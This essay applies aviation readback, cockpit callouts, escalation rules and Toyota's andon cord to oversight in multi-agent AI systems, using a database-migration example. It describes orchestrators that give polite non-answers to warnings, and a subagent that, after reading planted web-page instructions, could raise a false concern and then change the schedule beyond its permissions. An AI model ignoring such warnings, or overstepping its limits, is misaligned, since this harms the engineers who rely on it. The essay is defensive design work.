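KLM had another chance to avoid the collision when its flight engineer, hearing Pan Am promise to report once it was clear of the runway, asked whether the other aircraft was still there. The captain answered emphatically that it was clear and continued the takeoff. The engineer had raised a concern and received a bare assurance. Radio readback rules did not apply to questions inside the cockpit, so nothing obliged the captain to restate the worry. Restating it ("you think Pan Am may still be on the runway") might have led him to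 check by radio, but this is speculation, since a captain in a hurry can also restate a worry and dismiss it.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the controller told the helicopter crew 17 seconds before the collision to pass behind the jet. The crew may not have received the words "pass behind the", because someone in the helicopter was pressing the microphone key then. The crew replied that it had the traffic in sight and asked to keep its own distance by eye, and the controller approved.

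A full readback ("passing behind the jet") might have exposed the missing words, although 17 seconds left little time to correct anything. The larger problem was that the crew could sincerely report traffic in sight while looking at a different aircraft. Readback would not have caught this, because the words would match on both sides. In its January 2026 findings on the cause, the NTSB emphasized a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway's approach path and too much reliance on pilots to keep apart by eye.

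Similarly, an orchestrator can correctly repeat "the old tables are at risk" while looking at the wrong database. The subagent can catch this mistake only if the readback includes an identifier unique to one database.

### Laboratories and trauma rooms

Hospitals borrowed readback from aviation. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), laboratory staff asked whoever took a telephoned result to repeat it. This revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%), which the caller could then correct. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that readback exposes mistakes but not how many patients it protected. Some of the 29 errors would probably have been noticed anyway when somebody looked at the chart.

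El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, reviewed videos of 89 trauma cases at a children's hospital and identified 387 spoken orders. Staff closed the loop on 101 of them, and those orders were completed about 3.6 times as fast as the others. Speaking audibly or addressing a named person made no significant difference. The researchers didn't assign which orders would be confirmed, though, and staff may have confirmed simple or urgent ones more readily. Still, the result goes a little beyond the telephone study because it links confirmation to faster completion of the work.

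### What an exchange of messages cannot establish

Suppose two allied generals are camped on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes dawn, but he won't attack until he knows the other has agreed. The second agrees, but he won't attack until he knows his agreement got through. This "two generals" problem, which the database researcher Jim Gray made well known in 1978, has no solution.

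Suppose some finite exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. The enemy might capture its last messenger. The general who sent him cannot tell whether he arrived, so he must attack either way. For the attack to be joint, the other general must also attack either way. The exchange would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

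More confirmations will therefore never make both the orchestrator and the subagent certain, but they can order their actions so that losing the last message is harmless. If the orchestrator pauses the deletion before sending its readback, a lost readback leaves the subagent worried but the old tables intact. If it sends the readback first and plans to pause the deletion later, the subagent may be satisfied while the deletion is still going ahead on schedule.

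The other result concerns what a receipt shows. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet it carries, but the file can still be damaged on a disk or in memory at either end. Only the programs at the two ends can compare the finished copy with the original, so they have to make that check however reliable the network is. The paper describes a network at MIT in which one machine occasionally swapped two bytes while moving data through its own memory. Programmers relied on the checks on each link, which passed, but some source files of an operating system were corrupted, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

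"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also discusses the delivery receipts of an early computer network, which told the sender that a message had reached the other machine. According to the paper, an application seldom needs to know that. It needs to know whether the other machine acted on the message, and only the program that acted can report it. Mailbox receipts in agent software have the same limit. For the migration, the useful end-to-end check is to look at the schedule to see whether the deletion is paused.

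### A readback that an agent cannot fake

A pilot has to take in a heading to read it back. An orchestrator already has the concern as text in its context, and a language model can copy or paraphrase that text very accurately without changing its next action. Copying is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a pilot.

Tests partly support this. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to apply them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed to apply the ones they had defined correctly. Their failure rate was 0.55 when they had to recognise examples and 0.40 when they had to produce or edit them, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. These models date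 from 2025, and stating a definition is not the same as acknowledging a warning. The orchestrators that Mao and colleagues tested are closer to the migration. They usually acted on a risky answer even when another subagent's contradiction was in their context.

So the responder should have to supply something that isn't in the concern. A workable readback has three parts:

- The problem, in the responder's own words, with the consequence: what will happen, and when, if nobody acts.
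- The action now on hold, with its job number and its status as the scheduler reports it after the hold.
- The next step, with the name of whoever will take it and a time.

An orchestrator can write the first part by rephrasing the concern. To get the second part right, it has to open the schedule, and if it has also paused the correct job, it has already taken the most urgent action the concern required. It could still invent a status, so the subagent or a program should check the schedule independently.

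Before sending a concern, the subagent should write down the same three items from its evidence, so that it can check the readback against them as a controller checks one against the flight strip. A program can compare job numbers, times and table names exactly. The subagent compares the meaning, because no simple rule will recognise "the backup is flaky" as a misreading of "there will be no way back". If both agents run on the same model, they may misread a sentence in the same way, and the exact comparison gives some protection. Each concern should also have its own number, repeated in the readback, because an orchestrator with six copying subagents could easily attach an answer to the wrong one. Cardosi and colleagues found similar call signs in 15% of their reports, usually where a pilot had accepted a clearance meant for another aircraft.

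Designing a readback that exposes misreadings deserves more effort than getting subagents to check it carefully, because they can't catch a misreading that it hides. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose orchestrators misread 50 of every 1,000 concerns. A well-designed readback makes 45 of the misreadings visible, and subagents notice 60% of those, the rate for controllers in approach control. They catch 27, and 23 survive. Now suppose the readback mostly repeats the subagent's words and makes only 25 visible, but subagents notice 89% of those, the rate for en route controllers. They catch 22, and 28 survive.

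### The wrong readback at 02:02

The backup subagent writes down its three items and sends the concern at 02:01. At 02:02, the orchestrator replies that the restore test failed, that it has paused the backup job so the job can't overwrite anything, and that it will run a new backup once the copying finishes.

The reply is fluent and sensible, and every statement in it is true. A reader in a hurry would accept it. The comparison looks like this:

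| Item | What the subagent wrote down | First readback, 02:02 | Second readback, 02:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Backup won't restore; after 02:40 there is no way back | Restore test failed | Backup won't restore; after 02:40 there is no way back |
| Action on hold | Job 71, deletion of the old tables | Job 64, nightly backup | Job 71, status "paused" at 02:03 |
| Next step | Someone with authority decides about the deletion | New backup after the copying | Engineer paged to decide; deletion stays paused |

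The program flags the job number at once. The subagent notices that the acknowledgement leaves out the consequence, which explains the rest. The orchestrator thinks the concern is about the backup and has not connected it with the deletion. If the orchestrator had replied only "Got it" at 02:02, nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding until the tables were gone.

The subagent sends a short correction about only what can't wait. It tells the orchestrator that the job to hold is 71, which deletes the old tables at 02:40, and that job 64 is not the danger. It doesn't resend its whole report, since a longer message would give the orchestrator more to misread.

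The subagent then checks all of the second readback, including the parts that were right the first time. Cardosi and colleagues quote a controller who caught a pilot's mistake about where to turn but missed, in the same readback, that the pilot was climbing to 13,000 feet instead of 10,000. Here the second readback doesn't mention job 64, so the subagent checks the schedule. It finds the nightly backup still paused along with the deletion, and asks the orchestrator to release the backup.

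## Repeating a concern when the reply is missing or wrong

The orchestrator's first readback at 02:02 was wrong, but it was detailed enough for the backup subagent to see the mistake. The orchestrator could instead have sent no reply, or a merely polite one, and let the deletion go ahead. Pilots have the same problem when a colleague at the controls doesn't react to a warning, and airlines have rules for how often to repeat the warning and what to do if that fails.

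### Callouts and set replies

On an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. When the aircraft leaves its planned path, the monitoring pilot makes a callout, a short standard phrase naming the deviation, and the flying pilot gives a set reply and corrects the path. In one example from the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the monitoring pilot calls "1-dot high" when the aircraft is one mark above the glide path on the instrument's scale. The flying pilot answers "correcting" and returns to the glide path. In this advisory guidance, the FAA asks airlines to define in advance which deviations call for a callout, what the monitoring pilot says and when that pilot should take over.

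Code7700's *GAC Standard Callouts*, a model operations manual, has a fuller set of callouts for the approach to landing. The numbers in the callouts below are examples.

| Deviation | Monitoring pilot | Flying pilot |
|---|---|---|
| One dot off the glide path | "One dot high, increasing" | "Correcting" |
| 10 knots off the approach speed | "Airspeed 12 knots fast" | "Decreasing airspeed" or "correcting" |
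| Descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute | "Sink rate 1,200, increasing" | "Reducing sink rate" or "correcting" |
| Outside the limits for a stable approach, below 1,000 feet | "Unstabilized", the reason, "go around" | "Go around, flaps 20" |

The first three callouts give a measurement that the flying pilot can check against the instruments. The last one calls for action, because below 1,000 feet there is little time to discuss the cause. The monitoring pilot can check a reply of "correcting" within seconds by seeing whether the aircraft is returning to its path. For checklists, the FAA discourages generic answers such as "set" or "checked" and prefers the actual position of the switch, because the other pilot can confirm it.

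### Two calls without a proper reply

A missing reply can mean that the pilot flying is ill. Pilots call this subtle incapacitation when the person still looks normal. Under the "two communication" rule in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of ICAO's manual of aviation medicine, crew members should suspect incapacitation when a colleague does not respond appropriately to two spoken communications, or to one about a significant deviation from the flight path or from procedure. Transport Canada's *Pilot Incapacitation* has the same two triggers and gives "You're 100 feet below decision height" as an example of a warning serious enough to count alone. The international pilots' federation IFALPA kept the rule in new guidance issued in 2025, according to African Pilot (2025).

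In the FAA's example, a monitoring pilot who gets no response to two successive challenges says "I have control, going around" and climbs away from the runway. The chapter in ICAO's manual cites a 1984 study in which a British airline simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations during routine simulator checks. The second pilot took control safely in 399 out of 400 cases where there was no other major failure. Those crews may have expected something to go wrong, so the manual uses a lower success rate of 99 in 100 for real flights.

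Taking control can also be dangerous. Pope (1988), in *Order in the Cockpit*, imagined a captain who recovers just as the other pilot seizes the controls, remembers neither warning and refuses to let go. Most flight managers had added a sentence to the rule telling the monitoring pilot to assume command if the flight was about to become unsafe. Some softened this to "shall be prepared to assume command" for deviations not caused by illness. Pope thought a well-trained crew should never need the second warning, because the first is meant to get the pilots talking again.

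### A captain who kept answering

The two-communication rule works best when there is no reply. On 20 August 2011, a First Air Boeing 737 approaching Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic drifted to the right of its course in cloud. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002*, the captain probably believed that the autopilot was bringing the aircraft back. For 80 seconds the first officer tried to convince him otherwise. He pointed to the course instrument, which was at the end of its scale, and to the GPS, and mentioned the hill beside the airport. He then suggested abandoning the approach, but he phrased this as an opinion and did not say "go around". The captain acknowledged the suggestion and continued the approach.

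About ten seconds later the first officer said, "We're 3 mile final; we're not configged." He almost certainly meant that the approach was unstable and they had to go around. The captain took it as a reminder to prepare the aircraft for landing and called for more flap. The aircraft hit the hill, killing 12 of the 15 people on board.

The airline had a two-communication rule, but the first officer probably concluded that it didn't apply because the captain was answering, according to a passage of the investigation quoted on a pilots' forum in *The company’s two-communication rule in the FOM*. The airline had no guidance on what to do when a pilot replies but doesn't change an unsafe course. Dubinsky's *Captain ignored co-pilot’s warnings before plane crash in Canadian Arctic* quotes the board's conclusion that without clear policies on taking control, the first officer "likely felt inhibited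 from doing so".

This case matters more for AI agents than the silent pilot does, because a language model nearly always replies to a message. The ICAO manual has a category for the human equivalent, a pilot who is disoriented or obstinate "while physically able and vocally responsive", and describes it as the harder problem. A rule for subagents should therefore depend on what happens to the deletion, regardless of what the orchestrator has said about it.

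The wording of the warnings also mattered. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thought they failed because they described instrument readings and left out the consequence and the action required. It suggested "We are at risk of hitting the hill; we must go around." When investigators asked the airline's other 737 pilots how they would announce an unstable approach, some needed up to 90 seconds to find an answer. The report recommends practising a four-step escalation known as PACE (probing, alerting, challenging, emergency). A pilot may skip steps when time is short. A subagent could use the first three steps almost unchanged:

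| Step | Cockpit | Migration |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | "Captain, are you showing us below the glideslope?" | Is job 71 still due to run at 02:40? |
| Alerting | "Captain, I show us 1 dot below the glideslope." | Job 71 is still due to run, and the backup won't restore. |
| Challenging | "We are at risk of crashing. We have to go around." | If job 71 runs, there is no way back. Pause it, or name who decided that it should run. |
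| Emergency | "Captain, I have control." | I am passing this to the engineer. |

The backup subagent already knows about the danger at 02:01, so it should start with the second step. Probing would use several of its 39 minutes on a question it can answer by reading the schedule.

### How often pilots speak up

Standard phrases help only if people use them. For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were failures of monitoring, including 211 callouts that the pilot made late or left out.

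The crew or somebody else corrected only 18% of all deviations. The share was 35% for errors in flying and operating the aircraft, 14% for checklists and 6% for monitoring. Someone corrected 12 of the 211 late or missing callouts. A missing warning is hard to notice because nothing draws attention to it.

When monitoring the pilot who was flying, captains caught 27.9% of deviations and first officers caught 12.1%. The researchers couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer problems or mentioned fewer of the ones they noticed. They suggest first officers may worry that constantly pointing out small errors would make the cockpit tense. In an agent system, the subagent has the junior role, like the first officer.

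About two thirds of the missing callouts were "1,000 feet to go", due shortly before the aircraft levels off. A chime sounds at about the same point, and the autopilot normally levels the aircraft whether or not anybody speaks. More seriously, eleven approaches were unstable, and on eight of them the crew landed although the aircraft was still unstable at the last point where the airline's rules required a go-around. The monitoring pilot didn't state how far off the aircraft was, for example "twenty knots fast", on any of the eleven, and the airlines didn't require it.

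These figures don't mean that airline crews are careless, because Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated in well under 1% of their opportunities. In the 31 flights whose outcomes they analysed, 89% of deviations had no visible effect. The study had a single observer, so nobody could check his judgements, and he counted trivial lapses that other studies probably leave out. An earlier study based on airline safety observations found that crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study found 63%. Still, pilots often don't speak up, even though they are trained and examined on it. An operator shouldn't leave the second call to a subagent's discretion when a program can make it whenever a concern is open and the dangerous job is still due to run.

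### What an acknowledged warning leaves on the screen

Cockpit warning systems treat acknowledging a fault and fixing it as separate steps. On many airliners, a fault turns on an amber master caution light and a chime. Pressing the light stops both, but a message naming the fault stays on the display until the fault clears. The US rule for these alerts, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and lets the crew acknowledge and silence them unless they have to be continuous. According to Garmin's *System Alert Messages*, a manual for its cockpit displays, every message stays until somebody corrects the problem, and the crew has to acknowledge it again if the problem becomes more serious.

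The U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) lists three levels of alert. A warning needs an immediate response, a caution needs immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory needs awareness and perhaps a response. For the most urgent warnings, such as an approaching stall, FAA guidance quoted in the same document recommends a repeating tone that the crew cannot cancel until the danger is over. Similarly, crews respond to ground-proximity and collision warnings before looking for the reason. When the ground-proximity alert is "pull up", the crew applies full thrust and raises the nose at once. When the collision-avoidance alert is "climb", the flying pilot climbs, even if a controller has just said to descend.

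Crews will obey a warning instantly only if it is nearly always right. The US rule, quoted by the FAA (2022), therefore requires designers to keep unnecessary alerts to a minimum. If the alert system itself is faulty, the crew must be able to suppress its alerts, but not with a control that a pilot could operate by habit. The cockpit must also show clearly when an alert has been suppressed.

All of this applies well to a list of open concerns. When the orchestrator acknowledges a concern, the repeated messages should stop, but the entry should stay on the list until somebody closes it. If the danger increases, for instance because the deletion is brought forward to 02:20, the acknowledgement should lapse and the orchestrator should have to answer again. If an operator mutes a subagent that sends too many false alarms, the list should show that it is muted. Otherwise the engineer may take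 its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

### The set reply for an agent

The previous section's three-part readback is the full answer to a new concern. A repeated call needs something shorter that a program can check. For the migration, only two replies should count:

- Job 71 is paused, with the time at which the scheduler recorded it.
- Job 71 goes ahead, with the name of the person or agent who decided this and the reason.

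The second reply covers the case where the engineer knows of another copy and has let the deletion stand. The subagent can stop repeating its concern once the program has confirmed that the named decision-maker had the authority to decide. An orchestrator that needs time to think can pause the job first.

Any other response counts as no reply, including "noted" and "I'll look into it". "Job 71 is paused" also counts as no reply if the scheduler still shows the job as due, just as a pilot's "correcting" doesn't count if the aircraft stays too high.

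Two calls to the same responder are usually enough. Repeating a concern helps if the responder overlooked it, but a responder who misjudged it will probably misjudge it again, so somebody else has to look at it. Suppose that 15 of 100 concerns get no proper reply to the first call. The orchestrator was busy and overlooked ten of them, and it read the other five but judged them unimportant, as it would every time. If a second call succeeds for nine of the ten overlooked concerns, six remain. A third call would resolve at most one more, and it would delay passing the other five to another responder.

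The interval between calls depends on how soon the receiver can answer. The marine radar described in ManualsOnline's *Alerts* sounds its buzzer again if nobody acknowledges the alarm within 30 seconds after it is silenced. That suits a person standing at the display. An orchestrator that reads its messages only between steps would see a second call sent too early at the same time as the first. If its steps take about a minute, two minutes is a reasonable gap. The gap also has to be short enough that, after both calls, the next responder still has time to act before the harm occurs.

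Repeats can also overwhelm the receiver. If a storage server fails and 40 subagents each report it twice, the orchestrator gets 80 messages about one fault. Most of these can be avoided if each repeat updates the existing entry and a program combines concerns that name the same fault and the same threatened job, recording how many agents reported it. The program should not combine concerns just because their wording is similar. "The backup is slow" and "the backup won't restore" are different problems, and only the second is a reason to stop a deletion that relies on the backup. Concerns that threaten nothing irreversible can wait for the subagent's final report.

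### Why a subagent shouldn't take control

A subagent whose concern has gone unanswered twice should pass it to the next responder and leave its own permissions unchanged, partly because it is poorly qualified to take over. A first officer takes the controls after two unanswered calls, but a first officer is qualified to fly the whole aircraft and sees the same instruments as the captain. The backup subagent has tested one file, and it doesn't know what the engineer told the orchestrator earlier or whether other jobs depend on job 71.

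A second reason is that a rule giving subagents more power when nobody answers would be easy to abuse. A subagent that has read a web page with planted instructions could raise a false concern at a busy moment, wait for two calls to go unanswered and then change the schedule, as the rule allows. An honest but mistaken subagent would do the same without an attacker. The subagent and the orchestrator could also end up like Pope's two pilots wrestling over the controls. The subagent pauses job 71, the orchestrator sees an unexplained change and restarts the job, and each keeps undoing the other's work.

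The first officer has less freedom to act than the comparison suggests, though, because the airline grants the power to take over in advance, in writing, and trains first officers to use it. Even then, they may not take over. In 2010 a Boeing 737 overran the runway at Mangalore in India, killing 158 people, after the first officer had told the captain three times to go around. Investigators partly blamed ambiguous instructions about whether he could start the go-around himself. In a 2007 crash at Yogyakarta in Indonesia that killed 21 people, the first officer didn't take control even though company instructions told him to.

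The next responder may be out of reach. The engineer is asleep and her phone may be on silent, so the subagent would watch the deletion happen when a single command could have stopped it. Telling the subagent to try harder doesn't solve this. The operator can prepare for it by giving every subagent permission to pause a short list of jobs that are safe to delay, but not to cancel, edit or restart them. Job 71 belongs on that list because a mistaken pause would mean paying for another night of storage for the old tables, while a mistaken deletion could destroy the database. The subagent has this permission from the start of the job, and it doesn't grow when nobody answers. The engineer knows about the permission, and the pause leaves the decision to her.

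Jobs that are dangerous to delay, such as replacing a leaked password, should stay off the list, and the operator needs a second person on call for them. If the operator has arranged neither, the subagent can only keep paging people and recording that it did so, and sometimes the harm will happen. That is a real drawback of the rule, but an engineer who runs many such nights would probably accept it, because a subagent that gets around its limits when it is right will also do so when it is wrong, and will write its log with equal confidence both times.

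### Two calls to an orchestrator that carries on

Suppose the engineer had not given the subagents permission to pause anything on the night of the migration. The backup subagent raises its concern at 02:01. At 02:02 the orchestrator replies "Noted, thanks" and goes back to the results from the copying subagents. The program that checks replies finds neither a paused job nor a named decision. The schedule still shows job 71 due at 02:40, so the concern stays open.

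At 02:04 the subagent makes its second call. It says that job 71 will delete the only working copy at 02:40, and it asks the orchestrator to pause the job or name who decided that it should run. It leaves out the restore log, which the orchestrator already has. The orchestrator answers at 02:05 that it understands the seriousness of the backup problem and will cover it in the final report, which is due at 03:00, 20 minutes after the deletion.

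This reply is more polite than the first but no more useful. A subagent judging by tone might accept it, but the program checks the schedule again and finds job 71 unchanged.

At 02:06 the subagent uses its second route and pages the engineer. It lists the time of the deletion, the failed restore, and the two calls with the orchestrator's answers, in that order, and asks her whether job 71 should run. It also tells the orchestrator that it has paged her. The orchestrator can still pause the job while she wakes up, and if it does, she will know who paused it and why.

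## Setting a response deadline and a default for silence

The backup subagent paged the engineer at 02:06, but she may sleep through it. Before a job like this starts, the operator has to decide how long a concern can wait for an answer and what happens to the deletion if none comes. Toyota made both decisions for its assembly lines with the andon system.

### From the pull to the stop

A worker who notices a fault, or who can't finish a job in time, pulls a cord above the line or presses a button. A numbered lamp lights up on an overhead board and a tune plays, but the line keeps moving. The team leader sees the number and hurries to that station. If the two of them solve the problem before the line reaches the next "fixed position", they pull the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise it stops there. Toyota defined the fixed position as "the point at the end of one complete job"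 in a 1992 booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*.

Many accounts leave out the delay between pulling the cord and the line stopping. IT Revolution, which publishes for the software industry, wrote that "the pull actually stopped the line". Toyota UK also wrote in *Andon*, a page in its guide to the production system, that a pull "automatically halts production". When a reader asked how this fitted with the Kentucky plant's description of the cord as an alert, the company replied that both were essentially correct, since the team leader first has some time to deal with the problem.

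The time a team leader has to respond before the line stops depends on when the worker pulls the cord. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*, which draws on a handbook by Liker and Meier, puts it at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. If each job lasts 55 seconds, a worker who pulls after 40 seconds gives the team leader 15 seconds. If the worker pulls just before the fixed position, the line stops almost immediately.

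Ford had a cord before Toyota did. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) cites a 1931 book on Ford's River Rouge works, where a pull stopped the conveyor at once and the control room sent a mechanic if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. At Toyota, a pull gives the team leader a chance to resolve the problem before the line stops.

At Toyota, pulling the cord schedules a line stop, which happens unless someone cancels it. As Miller points out in *Fixed Position Stop System*, the line therefore also stops if the team leader never comes. The team leader could be helping at another station or might not have heard the tune, but silence has the same cautious result whatever the reason.

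### Why the fixed position is a safe place to stop

Workers along a line are usually in the middle of a task. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* warns that stopping the conveyor just anywhere would interrupt all of them and could lead to incorrect assembly. In Miller's example, a worker has tightened only some of a set of critical bolts and forgets the rest after the restart. When the line stops at the fixed position, everyone has just finished a job, so they all resume from a known state. Safety problems are an exception and stop the line immediately, wherever the car is.

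The stop also affects only part of the factory. Liker and Meier describe a line divided into segments, with small stocks of cars between them that last about ten minutes in total at most. When one segment stops, the next can keep working from the stock for a while.

An agent's job needs a similar place to stop, a safe checkpoint from which somebody can resume the work or undo it. For a copying subagent in the migration, that could be the end of a table, once the subagent has compared the number of rows in the old and new copies. Halfway through a table, nobody would know which rows had arrived. For the clean-up, it is just before job 71, which deletes the old tables, because everything before that can be undone.

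### How many pulls become stops

Counts of andon cord pulls are easier to find than counts of line stops, but the pull counts differ. Toyota's virtual tour of its Kentucky plant gave 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles, according to Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*. A 2007 BBC report cited by Lean Blog gave about 2,000 a week for the same plant. The two figures may refer to different years or different parts of the factory. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) describes frequent calls and one stop during a visit to Toyota City, but cautions that this isn't a rate.

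The best basis for estimating how many pulls stop the line is NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran with General Motors. In *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, Adler (1992) interviewed NUMMI's head of manufacturing, who put the final assembly line at about 100 pulls a day and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. With two shifts, that makes an hour a day. If the average stop lasted two minutes, 30 of the 100 pulls stopped the line. If it lasted 4.5 minutes, about 13 did. The two minutes are an assumption, but the estimate fits Lean Blog's account, in which team leaders solve most problems before the line has to stop.

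The 4.5-minute figure comes from a far worse day in 1985, when a car body line stopped 51 times in one eight-hour shift during the launch of a new model. Psych Safety's *Individual Involvement and Intervention in Quality Improvement Programmes* reports this from an article by Everett and Sohal. At 4.5 minutes each, the stops took up almost half the shift. Stopping by default can lose a lot of production time when faults are common, which is one reason Liker and Meier advise factories to stabilise their processes before they install the cord.

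Silva, a team leader at NUMMI and a critic of the plant's management, told Adler that group leaders had begun to run over and pull the cord again at once to keep the line moving, sometimes without finding out why the worker had pulled it. Adler's later interviews suggested that this was temporary. Still, the second pull is weak because it requires no reason. An orchestrator under pressure to finish by 03:00 could cancel a hold in the same way, so releasing a hold should require the same recorded name and reason as the set reply that lets job 71 go ahead.

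### Working back from 02:40

On the assembly line, the movement of the car sets the deadline. For an agent's concern, a program has to calculate it by working back from the moment the harm becomes irreversible:

**time to answer = time to the point of no return − time to decide − time to act − margin**

In the migration, the point of no return is 02:40, 40 minutes after the failed restore. The engineer may need 10 minutes to wake up, log in and check whether another copy exists. Pausing job 71 and confirming its status takes 2 minutes, and the operator keeps 8 minutes in reserve. That leaves 40 − 10 − 2 − 8 = 20 minutes, so the response deadline is 02:20. A response means taking up the concern and starting to decide, so a receipt alone at 02:19 wouldn't count.

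Operators often set such limits by category instead, for example 30 minutes for anything "high priority". A responder who takes up the concern at 02:31 would meet that target, but if she then needs ten minutes to think, she would decide at 02:41, one minute after the deletion.

Each term is an estimate. The time to decide is the easiest to get wrong because people tend to imagine themselves awake and at a desk, so a rehearsal at night would give a better figure. The margin should be larger when the point of no return could move. Job 71 has a fixed start time, but many jobs start as soon as the previous one finishes, which could be earlier than planned. A program should recalculate the deadline whenever the schedule changes. If somebody brings the deletion forward to 02:20, the time to answer drops from 20 minutes to zero.

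The result can also be negative. If the backup subagent finds the fault at 02:25, the formula gives 15 − 20 = −5 minutes. No responder can be expected to decide in time, so the hold has to come before the question. Toyota treats safety problems the same way.

The subagent may not know the schedule, so it can't do this calculation alone. It only has to name the threatened job correctly. A program can then look up the job's start time and take the other three figures from the plan, where the operator has recorded them for every irreversible step.

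### Four responders with five minutes each

Twenty minutes is enough to try several people in turn. Suppose the operator gives each of four responders five minutes to answer before passing the concern to the next, and each answers with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others.

| Concern reaches them at | Responder | Chance that nobody has answered five minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| 02:01 | Orchestrator | 30% |
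| 02:06 | Engineer in charge | 9% |
| 02:11 | Second engineer on call | 2.7% |
| 02:16 | Head of operations | 0.8% |

The ladder ends at 02:21, because the subagent took a minute to write the concern. That minute comes out of the margin.

The 0.8% failure rate assumes that the pages go out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole channel is down, for example because the paging account has expired or the server that sends the messages has failed. Then the chance that nobody answers is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%. A fifth responder would only lower it to 5.2%, and no number of responders could bring it below 5%. Adding a second channel that fails independently would instead lower it to about 1.1%, because both channels would be down only 0.25% of the time.

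The other assumption is just as weak. At two in the morning the three people on the ladder are probably all asleep, and a public holiday or company party that keeps one of them from answering may affect the others. If each responder has a 0.4 chance of answering instead of 0.7, all four fail to answer 13% of the time even when the channel works.

When the formula gives less than 20 minutes, the operator can page two people at once. This saves time but wakes more people, and each may assume the other is handling the concern. The first to accept should become the owner, and the other should see that they have accepted.

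### When the engineer acknowledges and falls asleep

Companies usually run such ladders through a paging service like PagerDuty, which notifies the person on call and moves on to the next one if nobody acknowledges within a set time. An acknowledgement stops the ladder, so the head of operations isn't woken when the engineer is already working on the problem. But the engineer could acknowledge the page at 02:08 and fall asleep again. Nobody would then be working on the concern, and nobody else would be notified.

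Paging services let the operator put a time limit on an acknowledgement. If the incident is still unresolved when the limit expires, the service reopens it and notifies people again. The andon system has the same safeguard, since the team leader's arrival doesn't cancel the stop.

The limit has to fit the deadline. With a 30-minute limit, the engineer's acknowledgement at 02:08 would stop further pages about the concern until 02:38. With a limit of 10 minutes, the time allowed for a decision, the service would reopen the concern at 02:18. If the service then tried her again for five minutes before moving on, it would page the second engineer at 02:23. If he answered at once, he could decide by 02:33 and have job 71 paused by 02:35, which is later than planned but works. An operator should also test whether a reopened page ever reaches a second person, because repeatedly calling the same sleeping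 engineer adds little.

An escalation ladder is also useless if nobody monitors the first channel. Lean Blog describes hospitals that route "stop the line" patient-safety calls to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes goes to voicemail.

### Choosing what silence does

With the ladder above and a single channel, about 58 of every 1,000 such concerns would get no answer. The default determines what happens to them. The table applies three broad types of default to the migration.

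| Default | Six copying jobs | Job 71 | What the engineer finds in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Finish | Runs at 02:40 | A new database with no way back if it has a fault |
| Stop everything | Stop at 02:21 | Doesn't run | A half-copied database, with the old tables intact |
| Continue only reversible work | Finish | Doesn't run | A complete copy, the old tables and one open concern |

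The question dialogs that continued by themselves in the summer of 2026 had the first default. It suits an operator who expects most concerns to be false alarms. Many will be, but holding the work can still be the better choice, as some invented figures show. Suppose that holding job 71 until morning costs $500 in storage and rescheduling, and that there is a 2% chance of a serious fault in the new tables, which would cost $1,000,000 if the company could not restore the old ones. Deleting the old tables without a working backup then has an expected cost of $20,000. Holding the job is worthwhile if the chance that the concern is right exceeds 500 ÷ 20,000, or 2.5%. Even if 38 of every 40 such concerns were false alarms, the company would do better to hold the deletion every time.

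Stopping everything is the easiest default to program, and it protects the old tables. But the copying is harmless, and stopping it would probably mean repeating the whole migration on another night. An operator who had to do that a few times because of false alarms would be tempted to switch the default off.

The third default is closest to the andon rule. Reversible work continues, and the hold covers only job 71 and whatever depends on it. The hold can begin at 02:01, when the subagent raises the concern, because it costs nothing until the deletion is due. If all four responders sleep through the night, the company loses $500, which hardly justifies waking the head of operations. The operator could page the engineer, try her once more and leave the rest of the ladder until morning. The full ladder is for jobs where a hold is expensive or impossible.

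A hold that depends on a message getting through will fail if the channel does, so it should sit in the scheduler, the program that starts the jobs. Before any irreversible job, the scheduler checks for an open concern that names it. If it finds one, or can't read the list of concerns, it doesn't start the job. The backup subagent could also crash before it raises a concern. To cover that case, the operator can make a successful restore test a condition for job 71, so that a missing result blocks the deletion too. Toyota did something similar on its automated machining lines, where a yellow light came on if a part failed to move through a section as expected, without the machine having to diagnose a fault.

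A hold should have no expiry time. If it lifts automatically after four hours, the deletion goes ahead even though nobody has answered. There can still be a deadline for responding, so the scheduler should page the engineer again when the working day begins.

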